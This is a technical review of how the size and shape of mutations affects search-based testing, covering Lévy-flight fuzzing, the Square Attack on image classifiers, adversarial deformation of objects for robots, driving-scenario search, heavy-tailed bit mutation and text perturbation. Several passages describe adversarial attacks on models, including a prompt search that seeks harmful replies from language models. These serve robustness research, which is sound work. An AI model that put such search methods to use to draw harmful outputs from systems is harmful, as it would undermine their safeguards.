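Fuzzing means running a program on many random or mutated inputs until it crashes or misbehaves. Böttinger (2016), in *Fuzzing binaries with Lévy flight swarms*, proposed choosing the mutations with Lévy flights, random walks whose step lengths follow a power law. The probability of a step of length l is proportional to l^(−1−α), with α between 0 and 2.

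His design divides the input file into equal-sized segments and runs two flights at once. One moves through positions in the file to choose which segment to change, while the other moves through the possible values of a segment to choose what to write there. The method tests compiled software, and its feedback is the number of basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) that a batch of inputs reaches for the first time. Counting them requires watching the program run, so the method is not strictly black-box.

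The feedback controls the tails. If t is the average number of new blocks per input and b is a constant that the tester sets, each flight uses

```
α = 2 / (1 + exp(b − t))
```

With b = 3, a batch that reaches no new blocks gives α = 0.09, and a batch that averages six new blocks gives α = 1.9. For a one-byte segment with steps of 1 to 255, about 38% of steps are longer than 16 at α = 0.09, compared with about 0.2% at α = 1.9. The fuzzer therefore searches nearby while it is finding new code and makes more long jumps when it isn't.

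Böttinger built a prototype but did not report any bugs found, coverage figures or budget, and he did not compare Lévy flights with a Gaussian or uniform walk. He based his case for them on the Lévy flight hypothesis from biology, under which such walks minimise search time when food is sparse, randomly placed, stationary and replenished. He argued that software bugs fit this description.

The analogy has two weak points. A long flight takes an animal more time than a short one, but a fuzzer runs the program once per step, whatever the step's length. Distance also has a clearer meaning for an animal. Böttinger measures a step as the numerical difference between two segment values, yet he groups the members of a fuzzing swarm by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which their inputs differ. Going from 127 to 128 is a numerical step of one, but it flips all eight bits. Whether the program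 handles the two values similarly depends on its code. The paper is best read as a proposal for an adaptive fuzzer, and it provides no evidence about which steps find bugs.

### The shape of a change

If the Lévy-Attack benefited from where it placed its changes, choosing their placement deliberately might help more. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) allows a fairly clean test of this.

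The attack receives the classifier's score for every class and tries to reduce the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. It starts by adding vertical stripes to the image. At each step it picks a square at a random position and pushes each colour channel inside it up or down to the maximum allowed change. It keeps the new image only if the gap shrinks.

The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. On an image 224 pixels wide, the default square starts about 50 pixels across and shrinks to about 3 after its area halves eight times. The search therefore makes both large and small changes without needing a heavy-tailed distribution.

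Andriushchenko and colleagues ran several versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 as the target. Each version could make at most 10,000 queries per image and change any pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some versions replaced the square with the same number of pixels scattered over the image. Every version found a failing input for practically every photograph, so the average number of queries is the useful comparison.

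| Direction of change | Scattered pixels | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Same for a whole colour channel | 339 | 73 |
| Random for each pixel value | 401 | 153 |

When the Square Attack changed all the selected pixels in a channel in the same direction, arranging them in a square instead of scattering them cut the average number of queries by a factor of 4.6. Rectangles needed 93 queries on average. Each arrangement proposed changing the same number of pixels by the same amount, although clipping cancels part of a change when a pixel is already at its limit. SignHunter, the rival attack with the lowest average, needed 129 queries on the same network, fewer than the Square Attack needed with scattered pixels.

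The researchers attribute this to the convolutional filters at the start of many image classifiers, which process small patches of neighbouring pixels. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole patch. With 100 pixels to change and a filter 3 pixels wide, a 10 × 10 square contains 64 complete patches, a 4 × 25 rectangle contains 46, and a 2 × 50 rectangle contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most. The proof covers only the first layer, and another shape might work better on a system that processes its input differently. The attack is still used on image classifiers, and *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) uses it as a black-box baseline.

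The Lévy-Attack did better with a few scattered pixels than with a change to the whole image, while the Square Attack did worse with scattered pixels than with a block. The norms probably explain much of this apparent conflict. L∞ measures only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker gains nothing by keeping changes sparse and can cover whole patches. Under L1, which adds up the changes to all pixels, each extra pixel uses up more of the limit. The Lévy-Attack's gains fit this explanation, since they were large for L1 and absent or negligible for L∞.

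### Choosing where to push

In robotics, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for slightly deformed objects that a robot could no longer manipulate. Their program moves a few "handle" points on a 3D model of the object, and the rest of the surface follows smoothly. The main comparison tested Contact-GraspNet, a model that proposes grasps from depth images, on 22 household items. The search used the share of 64 simulated grasps that succeeded as feedback. The standard budget was ten rounds of ten shapes.

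The study selected handles either at random from a pool of candidates or with a vision-language model given pictures of the object and a description of the task. It then searched for shapes with either plain Gaussian perturbation or an optimiser that keeps the best shapes and adds Gaussian noise to half of the handles each round. The table shows the average relative drop in the robot's success rate on the worst shape found.

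| Handle points | Plain Gaussian perturbation | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| Vision-language model | 65.1% | 76.3% |

Better handles increased the drop by about 2 percentage points under plain perturbation and about 8 with the optimiser. The choice of handles mattered much more when the search could build on its successes. Using every candidate point as a handle gave a drop of 71.4% with the optimiser, so a few well-chosen handles also worked better than a larger search space.

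The absolute figures are probably too high, because each is the worst result among many noisy measurements. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time and 100 deformations have no effect. With 64 grasps per shape, the worst deformation would still appear to cause a drop of around 16%. This bias affects all the versions, so it matters less for comparing them.

The vision-language model was not always a good guide either. When the robot had to open drawers, handles chosen by people produced a drop of 98.9%, compared with 61.9% for those chosen by the model. People also did better on one of two controllers for inserting plugs, by 74% to 67%. Structure helps if it matches the way the system fails, but a tester may not know in advance whether it does.

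Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, tested a similar idea in a simulator on Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving system. A scenario specifies the speed and lane changes of two other cars for every second. A conflict occurs when one of these cars and the self-driving car reach the same place within three seconds of each other. The search scores a scenario by how short these gaps are, and a gap of zero is a collision.

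The targeted operators pick a conflict and adjust the other car's speed just before it. They slow that car down if it would arrive first and speed it up if it would arrive second. For example, slowing a car by 2 metres per second for the last two seconds leaves it 4 metres short of the meeting point. The random operators change the speed or the manoeuvre at an arbitrary second. Many of these changes cannot affect the conflict because they come after the cars have passed the meeting point.

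Both versions started from random scenarios on a straight road. Over three runs of 1,600 search steps, the targeted operators averaged 197 collisions of 7 types, and the random ones averaged 123 collisions of 4 types. Chen and colleagues' full method, which first searches for scenarios with many conflicts and then applies the targeted operators, averaged 310 collisions of 11 types. The better starting point therefore added at least as much as the targeted operators had. Three runs is a small sample, and the paper reports no spread for the two simpler versions. The full method found between 9 and 12 types per run.

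The driving comparison does not show what caused the gain. The targeted and random operators differ in which car they change, when, in which direction, by how much and for how long. The random operators can also change lanes, while the targeted ones change only speed. Good timing is a plausible explanation, but a better typical step size could account for part of the gain.

### Has anyone isolated tail weight?

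None of these studies measures the effect of heavy tails alone, which would require keeping the typical step length and the distribution of directions the same and varying only how often very long steps occur.

| Study | Typical step length | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Lévy-Attack | Same rule, though δ adapts separately in each run | Concentration of the change on a few pixels |
| Lévy-flight fuzzing | No comparison | No comparison |
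| Square Attack | Same before clipping | Arrangement of the changed pixels |
| Geometric Red-Teaming, choice of handles | Same noise scale, similar number of handles | Which points moved |
| Driving scenarios | Not matched | Car, timing, direction, size and duration |

Goel and colleagues used Gaussian noise throughout, and Chen and colleagues used bounded changes to speed, so neither of these recent studies compares heavy-tailed with Gaussian steps.

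The evidence for structure is stronger, and the best of it comes from the Square Attack. Its 4.6-fold saving in queries cannot be compared directly with the Lévy-Attack's 4% to 22%, which refers to distance. These results also do not show that tail weight is unimportant, because none of these studies varied it separately.

A small change to the Boundary Attack would provide the missing test. The attack could keep its Gaussian directions and multiply each sideways step by a random factor with a median of 1. One version would draw this factor from a narrow distribution and the other from a heavy-tailed one. Both versions would need the same schedule for δ, because otherwise the automatic adjustment could cancel part of the difference. The heavy-tailed version would probably lose on images, where a long step in a random direction rarely helps. It would have a better chance on a driving scenario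 with only a few settings.

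## How many parts of a discrete input should change at once?

The speed of a simulated car can change by a little or a lot, but a cuisine setting either changes or stays the same. The usual distance measure for bit strings and lists of settings is therefore the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. An operator's step length is then the number of positions it changes.

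Standard mutation flips each of the n bits independently with probability 1/n, so it changes one position on average. With n = 100, it changes nothing in 37% of cases, one position in 37%, two in 18%, and more than four in only 0.3%. If the system is deterministic, an unchanged copy will give the same result, so the tester should draw again before querying. The rate 1/n gives the best chance of changing one particular position and nothing else. That suits problems where a search can improve one position at a time, but Doerr and colleagues argue that the usual advice to use 1/n overfits to such simple problems.

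### Crossing a gap of m bits

Their main example is the jump function. If |x| is the number of ones in a string x of n bits, the score is:

```
f(x) = m + |x|    if |x| ≤ n − m or |x| = n
f(x) = n − |x|    otherwise
```

The score rises with the number of ones in the string until only m zeros remain. Strings with fewer zeros score low, except the string of all ones, which has the highest score. An elitist search therefore gets stuck at m zeros. It escapes only if a single mutation flips all m zeros and none of the n − m ones.

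If the operator flips each bit with probability p, this happens with probability

```
p^m · (1 − p)^(n−m)
```

The logarithm of this expression is m ln p + (n − m) ln(1 − p). Its derivative is zero when m/p = (n − m)/(1 − p), which gives p = m/n. The best rate for crossing the gap therefore changes m positions on average.

With n = 100 and m = 8, a mutation at the standard rate flips exactly the right bits with probability 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. At the rate 8/n, the probability is 7.8 × 10⁻¹³, about 20,000 times as high. The higher rate makes the earlier climb much slower, because only 0.2% of its mutations change exactly one position. But the climb still takes at most about 240,000 mutations on average, by Doerr and colleagues' bound, while crossing the gap takes an average of 1.3 trillion.

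The same rate is best for lists of settings. If each setting has r possible values, a mutation must also pick the right new value for each of the m settings that must change, which divides the probability of success by (r − 1)^m at every rate. For example, if three settings in a list of 13 must change together and each has ten possible values, the expected wait is about 3.6 million mutations at rate 1/13 and 820,000 at rate 3/13.

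In practice the tester doesn't know m. For n = 100 and m = 8, using half the best rate makes the crossing about 5 times slower, and using double the best rate makes it 17 times slower. The slowdown from a given percentage error in the rate grows exponentially with m.

### Drawing the rate from a power law

Doerr and colleagues' solution is to choose a new rate for every mutation:

1. Draw a whole number a between 1 and n/2, with probability proportional to a^(−β), where β is greater than 1.
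2. Flip each bit independently with probability a/n.

The reasoning is similar to that for Cauchy steps, since the search makes mostly small changes and occasionally a large one. With n = 100 and β = 1.5, the operator draws a = 1 43% of the time and a ≥ 8 19% of the time. It changes exactly one position in 22% of mutations, compared with 37% for standard mutation, so it is somewhat slower on easy climbs.

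| Operator (n = 100) | Changes exactly 8 positions | Changes the right 8 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 1/n | 0.0007% | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Rate 8/n | 14.6% | 7.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Power law, β = 1.5 | 2.0% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |

The power law doesn't require knowing m, and it crosses the gap about 2,700 times as often as the standard rate. It is about 7 times slower than a fixed rate of 8/n, so a tester who can guess m to within a factor of two would do roughly as well with a fixed rate. The operator controls only how many positions change, so it still has to hit the right set of eight among 186 billion possible sets.

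The calculation agrees well with the paper's experiment, in which power-law mutation with β = 1.5 was at least 2,000 times faster than standard mutation for m = 8 at every length tested from 20 to 150. The calculated ratio of the two crossing probabilities is about 8,200 at length 20 and 2,500 at length 150.

The experiment probably did not run every search to the end. At a billion mutations per second, one run with standard mutation at n = 100 would take more than nine months, and the paper reports averages over 1,000 runs. *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Bambury, Bultel and Doerr, 2022) describes a shortcut for such cases called partial simulation. It runs the search until it gets stuck, then draws the remaining waiting time from its exact distribution. This is valid for comparing operators, but a measured speed-up can involve searches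 that would take too long for anyone to run in full.

Doerr and colleagues also proved a general bound. If T_opt is the expected number of queries with the best fixed rate for a given m, the power law needs at most

```
O(m^(β − 0.5)) · T_opt
```

queries for any fixed β between 1 and 3 and any m from 2 to n/2. With β = 1.5, the extra factor grows in proportion to m. Some loss is unavoidable when m is unknown. The researchers proved that for any constant c and any way of drawing the rate at random, once n is large enough there is some m for which the search takes at least c√m times as long as T_opt. The theory therefore favours a β close to 1, but their experiments showed no significant gain from going below 1.5.

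### Which gaps can a tester afford to cross?

The factor of 2,700 is less decisive than it sounds, given the waits themselves. The table shows these waits as the expected number of mutations needed to cross a gap with n = 100.

| Gap m | Rate 1/n | Rate m/n | Power law, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 18,000 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 0.7 million | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 262 million | 20 million | 66 million |
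| 8 | 25,000 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 9.3 trillion |

With 50,000 queries, a tester can reasonably hope to cross only the two-bit gap, where the power law does slightly worse than standard mutation. The power law has a large advantage only on gaps that no operator in the table can cross in a realistic number of queries. Testers can run fast software tests millions of times, so they might benefit from the power law at m = 3 or 4, but they usually can't run tests of a language model or a driving simulator that often.

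These waits are so long because the jump function has a single target. Bambury and colleagues doubt that real problems require such a perfect jump. In their extended version, the gap is δ bits wide and starts k bits from the optimum, with δ no larger than k. A search stuck at the edge has k wrong bits, and flipping any δ of them takes it across the gap. If every input beyond the gap counts as a failure, the function is a simple model of a failing region.

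Suppose that n = 100, k = 16 and δ = 4. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the 16 wrong bits. Considering only jumps that change exactly four positions, the expected wait is about 144,000 mutations at the standard rate, 11,000 at rate 4/n, and 36,000 with the power law. The best rate depends on the width of the gap, not on the distance to the optimum. A gap that was out of reach with one target can now be crossed in a practical number of mutations, and the power law is still four times faster than standard mutation.

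Bambury and colleagues proved that δ/n is the best fixed rate for large n and that the power law stays within a factor of order δ^(β − 0.5) of it. The proof requires k to be at most n^(1/3)/ln n, which is only about 4 even for strings of 100,000 bits. Their experiments went beyond this limit, up to k = n/4. In all five settings, δ/n was the fastest of three fixed rates and 1/n the slowest, while the power law took roughly the same multiple of the best time.

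They also tested stagnation detection, which flips exactly one bit per mutation until it has probably tried every such change, then exactly two, and so on. On the original jump function with m = 4, this was about three times faster than the best fixed rate. It loses that lead when there are many ways across the gap, because it still works through the smaller changes first. In the example with 1,820 ways across, and with a typical setting for how long to persist, it would use about 1.6 million mutations on changes of one, two and three bits, then need only about 2,200 four-bit mutations. The power law is therefore the safer choice when failures may form regions.

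If failing inputs are common everywhere beyond a certain distance, random sampling will find them and the search hardly needs a special operator. The power law is most useful when failures are too rare for random sampling to find but common enough that a multi-part change has a fair chance of hitting one.

### Vertex cover and maximum cut

*Escaping Large Deceptive Basins of Attraction with Heavy-Tailed Mutation Operators* (Friedrich, Quinzan and Wagner, 2018) compares the power law with an operator called cMut. With probability p, cMut flips one bit. Otherwise it picks a number from 2 to n, each equally likely, and flips that many bits. It therefore makes very large changes much more often than the power law does, but moderate ones less often. With n = 100 and p = 0.5, cMut flips exactly eight bits in 0.5% of mutations, compared with 2.0% for the power law.

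Their first problem, minimum vertex cover, asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They considered networks with two groups of points, of sizes m and n − m, in which every point links to every point in the other group. The smaller group is the answer, but a search can get stuck on the larger one. For m up to n/3, earlier work had proved that standard mutation can need at least on the order of m·n^(m−1) queries. It had also proved that the power law needs at most on the order of n^β · 2^m. Friedrich and colleagues proved that cMut needs only about n log n. The paper has no vertex cover experiment.

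They did run experiments on maximum cut, which asks for a set of points that maximizes the total weight of the links leaving it. The main test network had two groups of 50 points. Links from the first group to the second had weight 1, and links in the other direction had weight 1.01. Choosing exactly the first group therefore scores 2,500, and choosing exactly the second scores 2,525. The table shows average scores over 100 runs.

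| Operator | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mutation | 1,609.5 | 2,263.7 | 2,500.0 |
| Power law, β = 1.5 | 1,705.4 | 2,503.4 | 2,513.8 |
| Power law, β = 2 | 1,761.4 | 2,513.1 | 2,514.6 |
| cMut, p = 0.5 | 1,618.3 | 2,521.5 | 2,525.0 |

The power law was ahead after 100 steps, but cMut reached the optimum in every run by step 10,000. The structure of the network gives the power law practically no chance of escaping the local optimum. From the first group, the only change that raises the score is to flip all 100 bits at once. The power law almost never does this because its rate never exceeds 1/2, whereas cMut does it about once in 200 mutations. The power law's final score is consistent with slightly more than half of its runs happening to climb towards the better group from the start. The score of exactly 2,500.0 for standard mutation is odd, because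 about half of its runs should also have climbed towards the better group.

In both problems the better answer is the exact opposite of the local optimum, and this relationship strongly favours cMut. Testers rarely have reason to expect such a relationship. When Friedrich and colleagues removed 90% of the links at random, the best averages after 10,000 steps were almost equal, at 256.3 for cMut, 255.9 for the power law and 255.2 for standard mutation.

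### Large changes with a repair step

A mutation that changes many positions may contain one useful change among several harmful ones. In *Fast Mutation in Crossover-based Algorithms*, Antipov, Buzdalov and Doerr (2022) studied a search that tries to keep the useful change.

1. Draw a number λ from a power law, then draw a number of bits ℓ that averages λ.
2. Make λ copies of the parent, flip ℓ random bits in each, and keep the best copy.
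3. Make λ new strings by taking each bit from that copy with probability 1/λ and from the parent otherwise.
4. Replace the parent with the best new string if it scores at least as well.

The third step, crossover, undoes most of the changes and gives the search several chances to keep the helpful ones. On OneMax, a test problem that scores a string by its number of ones, the expected number of queries grows only in proportion to n when β is between 2 and 3. The same algorithm can't achieve this with any fixed rate.

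All the power-law versions except the one with β = 2.1 beat the simple one-parent search from about 1,000 bits, but some needed about a million bits to beat a search that always flips exactly one bit. On satisfiability problems, where the goal is to find true-or-false settings that meet as many logical conditions as possible, both the one-bit search and a version that adjusted λ during the run under a suitable cap stayed ahead of the power-law versions. Few test inputs have a million settings, so on these results testers have little reason to adopt the method for easy landscapes.

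Choosing search parameters at random is more worth considering when the search must cross a gap, as it must on jump functions. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) drew the mutation rate, crossover probability and population sizes from power laws. *Lazy Parameter Tuning and Control* (2021) also chose all the parameters at random, and reports a very large improvement on jump functions but a slowdown on OneMax, probably by a logarithmic factor.

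The most recent extension, *Generalized Heavy-tailed Mutation for Evolutionary Algorithms* (Eremeev, Silaev and Topchii, 2026; translated from a 2024 Russian paper), replaces the exact power law with the broader class of regularly varying distributions, whose tails behave roughly like a power law. It proves that the linear time on OneMax still holds under suitable conditions. OneMax has no local optima, so the proof does not show whether these distributions help a search escape them.

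### When large changes break the input

Every string of bits is a valid input to a jump function, but real systems reject some inputs as malformed. If each change independently leaves a file valid with probability 0.9, eight changes leave it valid 43% of the time and 50 changes only 0.5% of the time. If the program rejects malformed files immediately, most of the search budget will then go to running its error-checking code. For text, even defining a single change is hard.

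A search can sometimes learn from invalid inputs. Doerr and colleagues applied their operator to the matching problem, which is to choose as many links in a network as possible without any two sharing a point. Their score ranks candidates first by how badly they break this rule, and only then by how many links they contain, so a search can return to valid candidates step by step. This requires a graded measure of invalidity, which a tester may be able to compute for a list of settings but often can't get from a program that just reports an error.

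As with Cauchy steps, large changes do the most harm when a search discards its parents, and *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) gives the same warning about high mutation rates. Children that are exact copies of their parent preserve good inputs. With n = 100, standard mutation produces such copies 37% of the time, compared with only about 18% for the power law with β = 1.5.

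### Stacked edits in the AFL fuzzer

Fuzzers have long made many changes at once. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a widely used tool for finding bugs in programs, has a "havoc" stage that applies multiple random edits to a file before running the program on it. According to the comments in Chromium's copy of its settings, AFL picks the number of edits at random from 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

If AFL's seven stack sizes are equally likely, the median is 16 edits and the mean is about 36. AFL uses at least 64 edits in 29% of stacks, whereas a Poisson distribution with the same mean would produce that many about twice in 100,000 draws. Each size is double the previous one and equally likely, so the probability per whole number falls roughly as 1/k for k edits. This is similar to a power law with β = 1, which has a heavier tail than the β = 1.5 that Doerr and colleagues recommend. The distribution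 is not strictly heavy-tailed because it is capped at 128 edits, but it behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution within its range.

Doerr and colleagues discuss a closely related older scheme that cycles through the rates 1/n, 2/n, 4/n, and so on. They note that choosing among these rates at random would work similarly, and that both versions become exponentially slower than the best rate as m grows, unless m is close to a power of two. The slowdown is small at moderate sizes. For n = 100 and m = 12, which lies between the powers of two 8 and 16, choosing among the six rates from 1/100 to 32/100 is only about 6.5 times slower than using the best fixed rate.

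The theory applies only loosely to AFL, because a single edit can change more than one bit. Some edits delete or copy whole blocks, so a stack of two can change more of a file than a stack of 64. Deleting a block also shifts everything after it, and Hamming distance isn't defined for files of different lengths. The number of edits also doesn't scale with the size of the input. Even if every edit changed one random byte, 128 edits would alter about 72% of a 100-byte file but almost none of a one-megabyte file.

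AFL's successor, AFL++, originally kept the same range, as one revision in Android's source code shows. A later revision there lowers the largest exponent from 7 to 4, which leaves stacks of 2, 4, 8 or 16 edits and cuts the average to 7.5. The sizes still vary widely, but their distribution can hardly be called heavy-tailed. The comment beside the setting doesn't explain the change, but very large stacks may have produced too many invalid files. Other fuzzers avoid a fixed choice by learning which edits to use as they run. A useful experiment would use AFL's types of edit, vary only the distribution of stack sizes, and count the bugs found in programs with strict and lenient input formats.

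## What counts as a small change to a text?

The rule `child = parent + σz` needs numeric input, but a sentence is a sequence of characters. A program can add noise to the characters' numeric codes and round the results, but the order of the codes is unrelated to meaning, so a short step is no more likely to preserve the meaning than a long one. For example, the code for *c* is 99, and changing it by one turns "cat" into "bat" or "dat".

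Gaussian noise can be added to a sentence only after the tester chooses a way to represent the sentence as numbers. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes how an earlier method, Text-CRS, turns a text into a table with one row per word and fills any spare rows with padding. Each row is a word embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Adding noise to the table and reordering its rows are both well defined. But the noisy rows almost never match real words, so a tester who can only send text to the system needs a way to turn them back into words.

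### From characters to descriptions

Most text operators avoid this problem by editing the text directly. They work at several levels, shown here for the sentence "The library is open on Monday."

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Characters | "library" becomes "libary" |
| Tokens | the piece "ing" follows "open" |
| Words | "open" becomes "closed" |
| The whole sentence | a paraphrase replaces it |
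| A described attribute | the tone becomes friendlier |

Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model processes. A tiny character edit can replace a token. For example, some vocabularies have separate entries for "apple" and "Apple". *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested embedding models on matching claims with fact-checks, and found that changes in capitalisation significantly harmed models with case-sensitive vocabularies but caused little or no loss in the others.

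Word-level edits can also target meaning. *Sentence Smith* (2025) converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, edits the graph and generates a new sentence from it. Its five edits include negation, replacing a word with its opposite, and swapping roles, which would turn "The dog chased the cat" into "The cat chased the dog".

An attribute operator, such as the one in STELLAR, changes a description of the text, and a language model writes the text from that description. Changing one setting, such as politeness, is a small change to the description but may alter every word of the text.

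### Three distances

Edit distance is the smallest number of basic edits that turn one text into another. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) defines the Levenshtein version as allowing insertions, removals and substitutions. A tester can count these edits in characters, tokens or words.

Embedding distance compares vectors. A sentence encoder E maps a whole text to one vector, and the distance between texts x and y is often

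```
1 − cos(E(x), E(y))
```

This is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Behavioural distance compares what the system does with the two texts. For a system that returns only answers, it can be the share of test cases on which the answers differ. For a system that returns probabilities, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the output distributions for the two texts and M is their average, this is

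```
JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)
```

where KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) under P. Identical distributions give 0. Unlike the other two distances, behavioural distance uses up queries.

Suppose an assistant reads the notice "The library is open on Monday" and answers the question "Can I visit the library on Monday?" One operator inserts "not" into the notice, and another paraphrases it. The table assumes a correct answer each time and uses a simple embedding, a vector that counts how often each word occurs.

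| Distance from the original | "The library is not open on Monday" | "On Monday, people can visit the library" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 7 |
| Embedding distance, word counts | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Behavioural distance | 1 (yes becomes no) | 0 (still yes) |

The insertion is a smaller change than the paraphrase by edit distance but a larger one by behavioural distance. It is also smaller under the word-count embedding, but that embedding would put the two sentences about the dog and the cat at distance zero. A learned encoder may rank either change as smaller.

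*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) tests how encoders respond to such insertions by adding an article or the word for "not" at random positions in Dutch and English sentences and measuring how far the embedding moves. If an encoder captures meaning, "not" should move the embedding further. This happened with GroNLP, a Dutch model, on short descriptions of job skills, where the two distributions of similarity overlapped by only about 2%. With fastText, an older method, "not" moved the embedding less than an article did. An encoder based on MPNet sometimes produced a vector pointing almost the opposite way after a single insertion. The test is crude, because a misplaced article makes a sentence ungrammatical and a misplaced "not" may not reverse its meaning. Still, it shows that testers can't rely on a threshold on embedding distance without first checking the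 encoder on changes like these.

### Interpolating between two texts

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for harmful replies from language models that places prompts in a continuous space in two ways. In the first, a language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for how indirect it is and for how much authority the speaker claims. The two scores give the prompt a position in a square, and an operator can try to shift it along either axis. Many prompts share the same position, so the scores don't determine the new text. A language model has to write it, and the result may score differently from the target.

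The second way uses a sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. One of the search's operators interpolates between two prompts:

1. Encode the prompts as vectors e₁ and e₂.
2. Choose λ between 0 and 1 and compute e_new = λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂.
3. Decode e_new back to text.
4. Query the system with that text.

With λ = 0.8, the intended step length is one-fifth of the distance from e₁ to e₂. If the encoder gives every text a vector of length 1, the second step already produces a vector that no text has. For example, the midpoint of two such vectors at right angles has length 0.71.

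Decoding is the larger problem because the encoder only turns text into vectors, and Munshi and colleagues do not name a decoder to turn vectors back into text. If a language model blends the two prompts instead, λ may have little influence on how far the child moves. A tester can check this by encoding the child and measuring how far it moved.

Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, showed that a simple decoder can badly distort step lengths. They studied a privacy method that adds random noise to a word's embedding and outputs the word nearest to the result. At every noise level and with several sets of embeddings, the method nearly always returned either the original word or a very distant one, even though one would expect small amounts of noise to produce synonyms. In one example, it changed "Oak Drive" to "poplar drive", which is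 reasonable, but also "depression" to "evanston".

This follows from the geometry. The noisy point is closer to a word at distance D than to the original only if the noise moves it more than D/2 in that word's direction. In n dimensions, the part of a random vector that points in any given direction is typically about 1/√n of its length. With 300 dimensions, the noise must therefore be about 8.7 times as long as D to have a fair chance of moving the point that far. But a word's nearest neighbour is far away, and thousands of other words are only slightly further. Noise that can reach the nearest neighbour can reach each of them almost as easily, so the noisy point is more likely to end up closer to one of them.

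This kind of decoding could hide the difference between Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise, since both might produce a mixture of unchanged words and distant ones. The noise can also be much larger than σ suggests, because σ applies to every coordinate. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reconstructs text from sentence embeddings, and found that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 roughly halved the F1 score of the recovered text. In 768 dimensions, a noise vector with this σ has a length of about 2.8, nearly three times that of an embedding of length 1.

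A model built to decode whole sentences avoids the nearest-word problem. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses one called SONAR to search for paraphrases that mislead image models. These models must mark the object in a picture that matches a description, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert. The search draws vectors from a Gaussian initially centred on the original description's vector, decodes them and scores each text by how badly the image model marks the object. It then shifts the Gaussian towards the higher-scoring vectors, with a penalty for moving its centre away from the original. Gaussian noise on a sentence is well defined here, but how much the text changes still depends on the decoder.

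### What would a heavy tail mean for text?

A tester could draw the number of edits from a power law, as Doerr and colleagues did for bit strings and AFL roughly does for program input files. This method is weaker for prompts because one inserted word can matter more than seven changed ones, as the library example shows.

Another option is to draw the embedding distance from a heavy-tailed distribution. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) comes close to testing this. It adds Gaussian, uniform, exponential or wave-shaped noise to vectors from which a model reconstructs a text, and finds that accuracy falls in much the same way for all four. But none of these distributions has a heavy tail like that of the Cauchy distribution. The experiment also rescales all noise to the same length, so only its direction can differ, as in the Lévy-Attack.

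The third option is to vary how freely a language model may rewrite the parent. Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, using a search in which a model repeatedly rewrites the code of an optimisation algorithm. For each rewrite, they drew a percentage from Doerr and colleagues' power law with β = 1.5 and told the model to change that share of the code.

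GPT-4o roughly followed such requests, while GPT-3.5 made large changes whatever the percentage. Over five runs of 100 programs each, GPT-4o improved the algorithms faster than the original search with a handwritten prompt, but did no better, or slightly worse, with one that ChatGPT wrote. GPT-3.5 did not beat the original search with either prompt. The original search told the model only to refine or redesign the program, without giving a percentage. The gain could therefore come from specifying any percentage at all. A run with a fixed percentage would have separated this from the effect of the tail.

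So only the third option has been tested directly, and that test was about algorithm design. None of the studies described here compared heavy-tailed and light-tailed steps in a search for prompts that cause failures.

A language model asked to rewrite a text freely may still change it only slightly. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had language models mutate a program 300 times in a row, in 150 chains that used 50 different prompts. The median chain produced only about ten distinct program structures, and most of the variation consisted of small substitutions within them. The amount of variation depended heavily on the prompt. One of the most repetitive prompts produced fewer than 10 different programs, while one of the least repetitive produced over 250, about as many as a conventional random operator. The distribution worth reporting is therefore the measured distances between parents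 and their children, whatever distribution the tester requested.

### Training a model to control its step length

Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, trained a language model to produce changes of a requested size, measured by behaviour. Their search evolves trading strategies written in plain English, which the model also translates into executable programs. Each program reads past market data and returns four yes-or-no signals for every hour, such as whether to buy. The distance between two programs a and b is the share of the N hours on which any signal differs:

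```
d(a, b) = (1/N) · (number of hours t on which a(t) ≠ b(t))
```

This compares two programs on the same data, whereas a prompt search would compare two inputs to the same system.

To make training data, the researchers damaged good programs step by step with random edits, then reversed the sequences. This gave about 45,000 examples of changes, most of which improved the program. They ran both versions of each program and labelled the change low, medium or high by the distance between them, with boundaries at 0.165 and 0.466. In the first stage of training, the model, Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate a selection of these changes when given their labels. In the second stage, it learned from pairs of programs derived from the same parent, and the training favoured the one whose measured distance better fitted the requested label.

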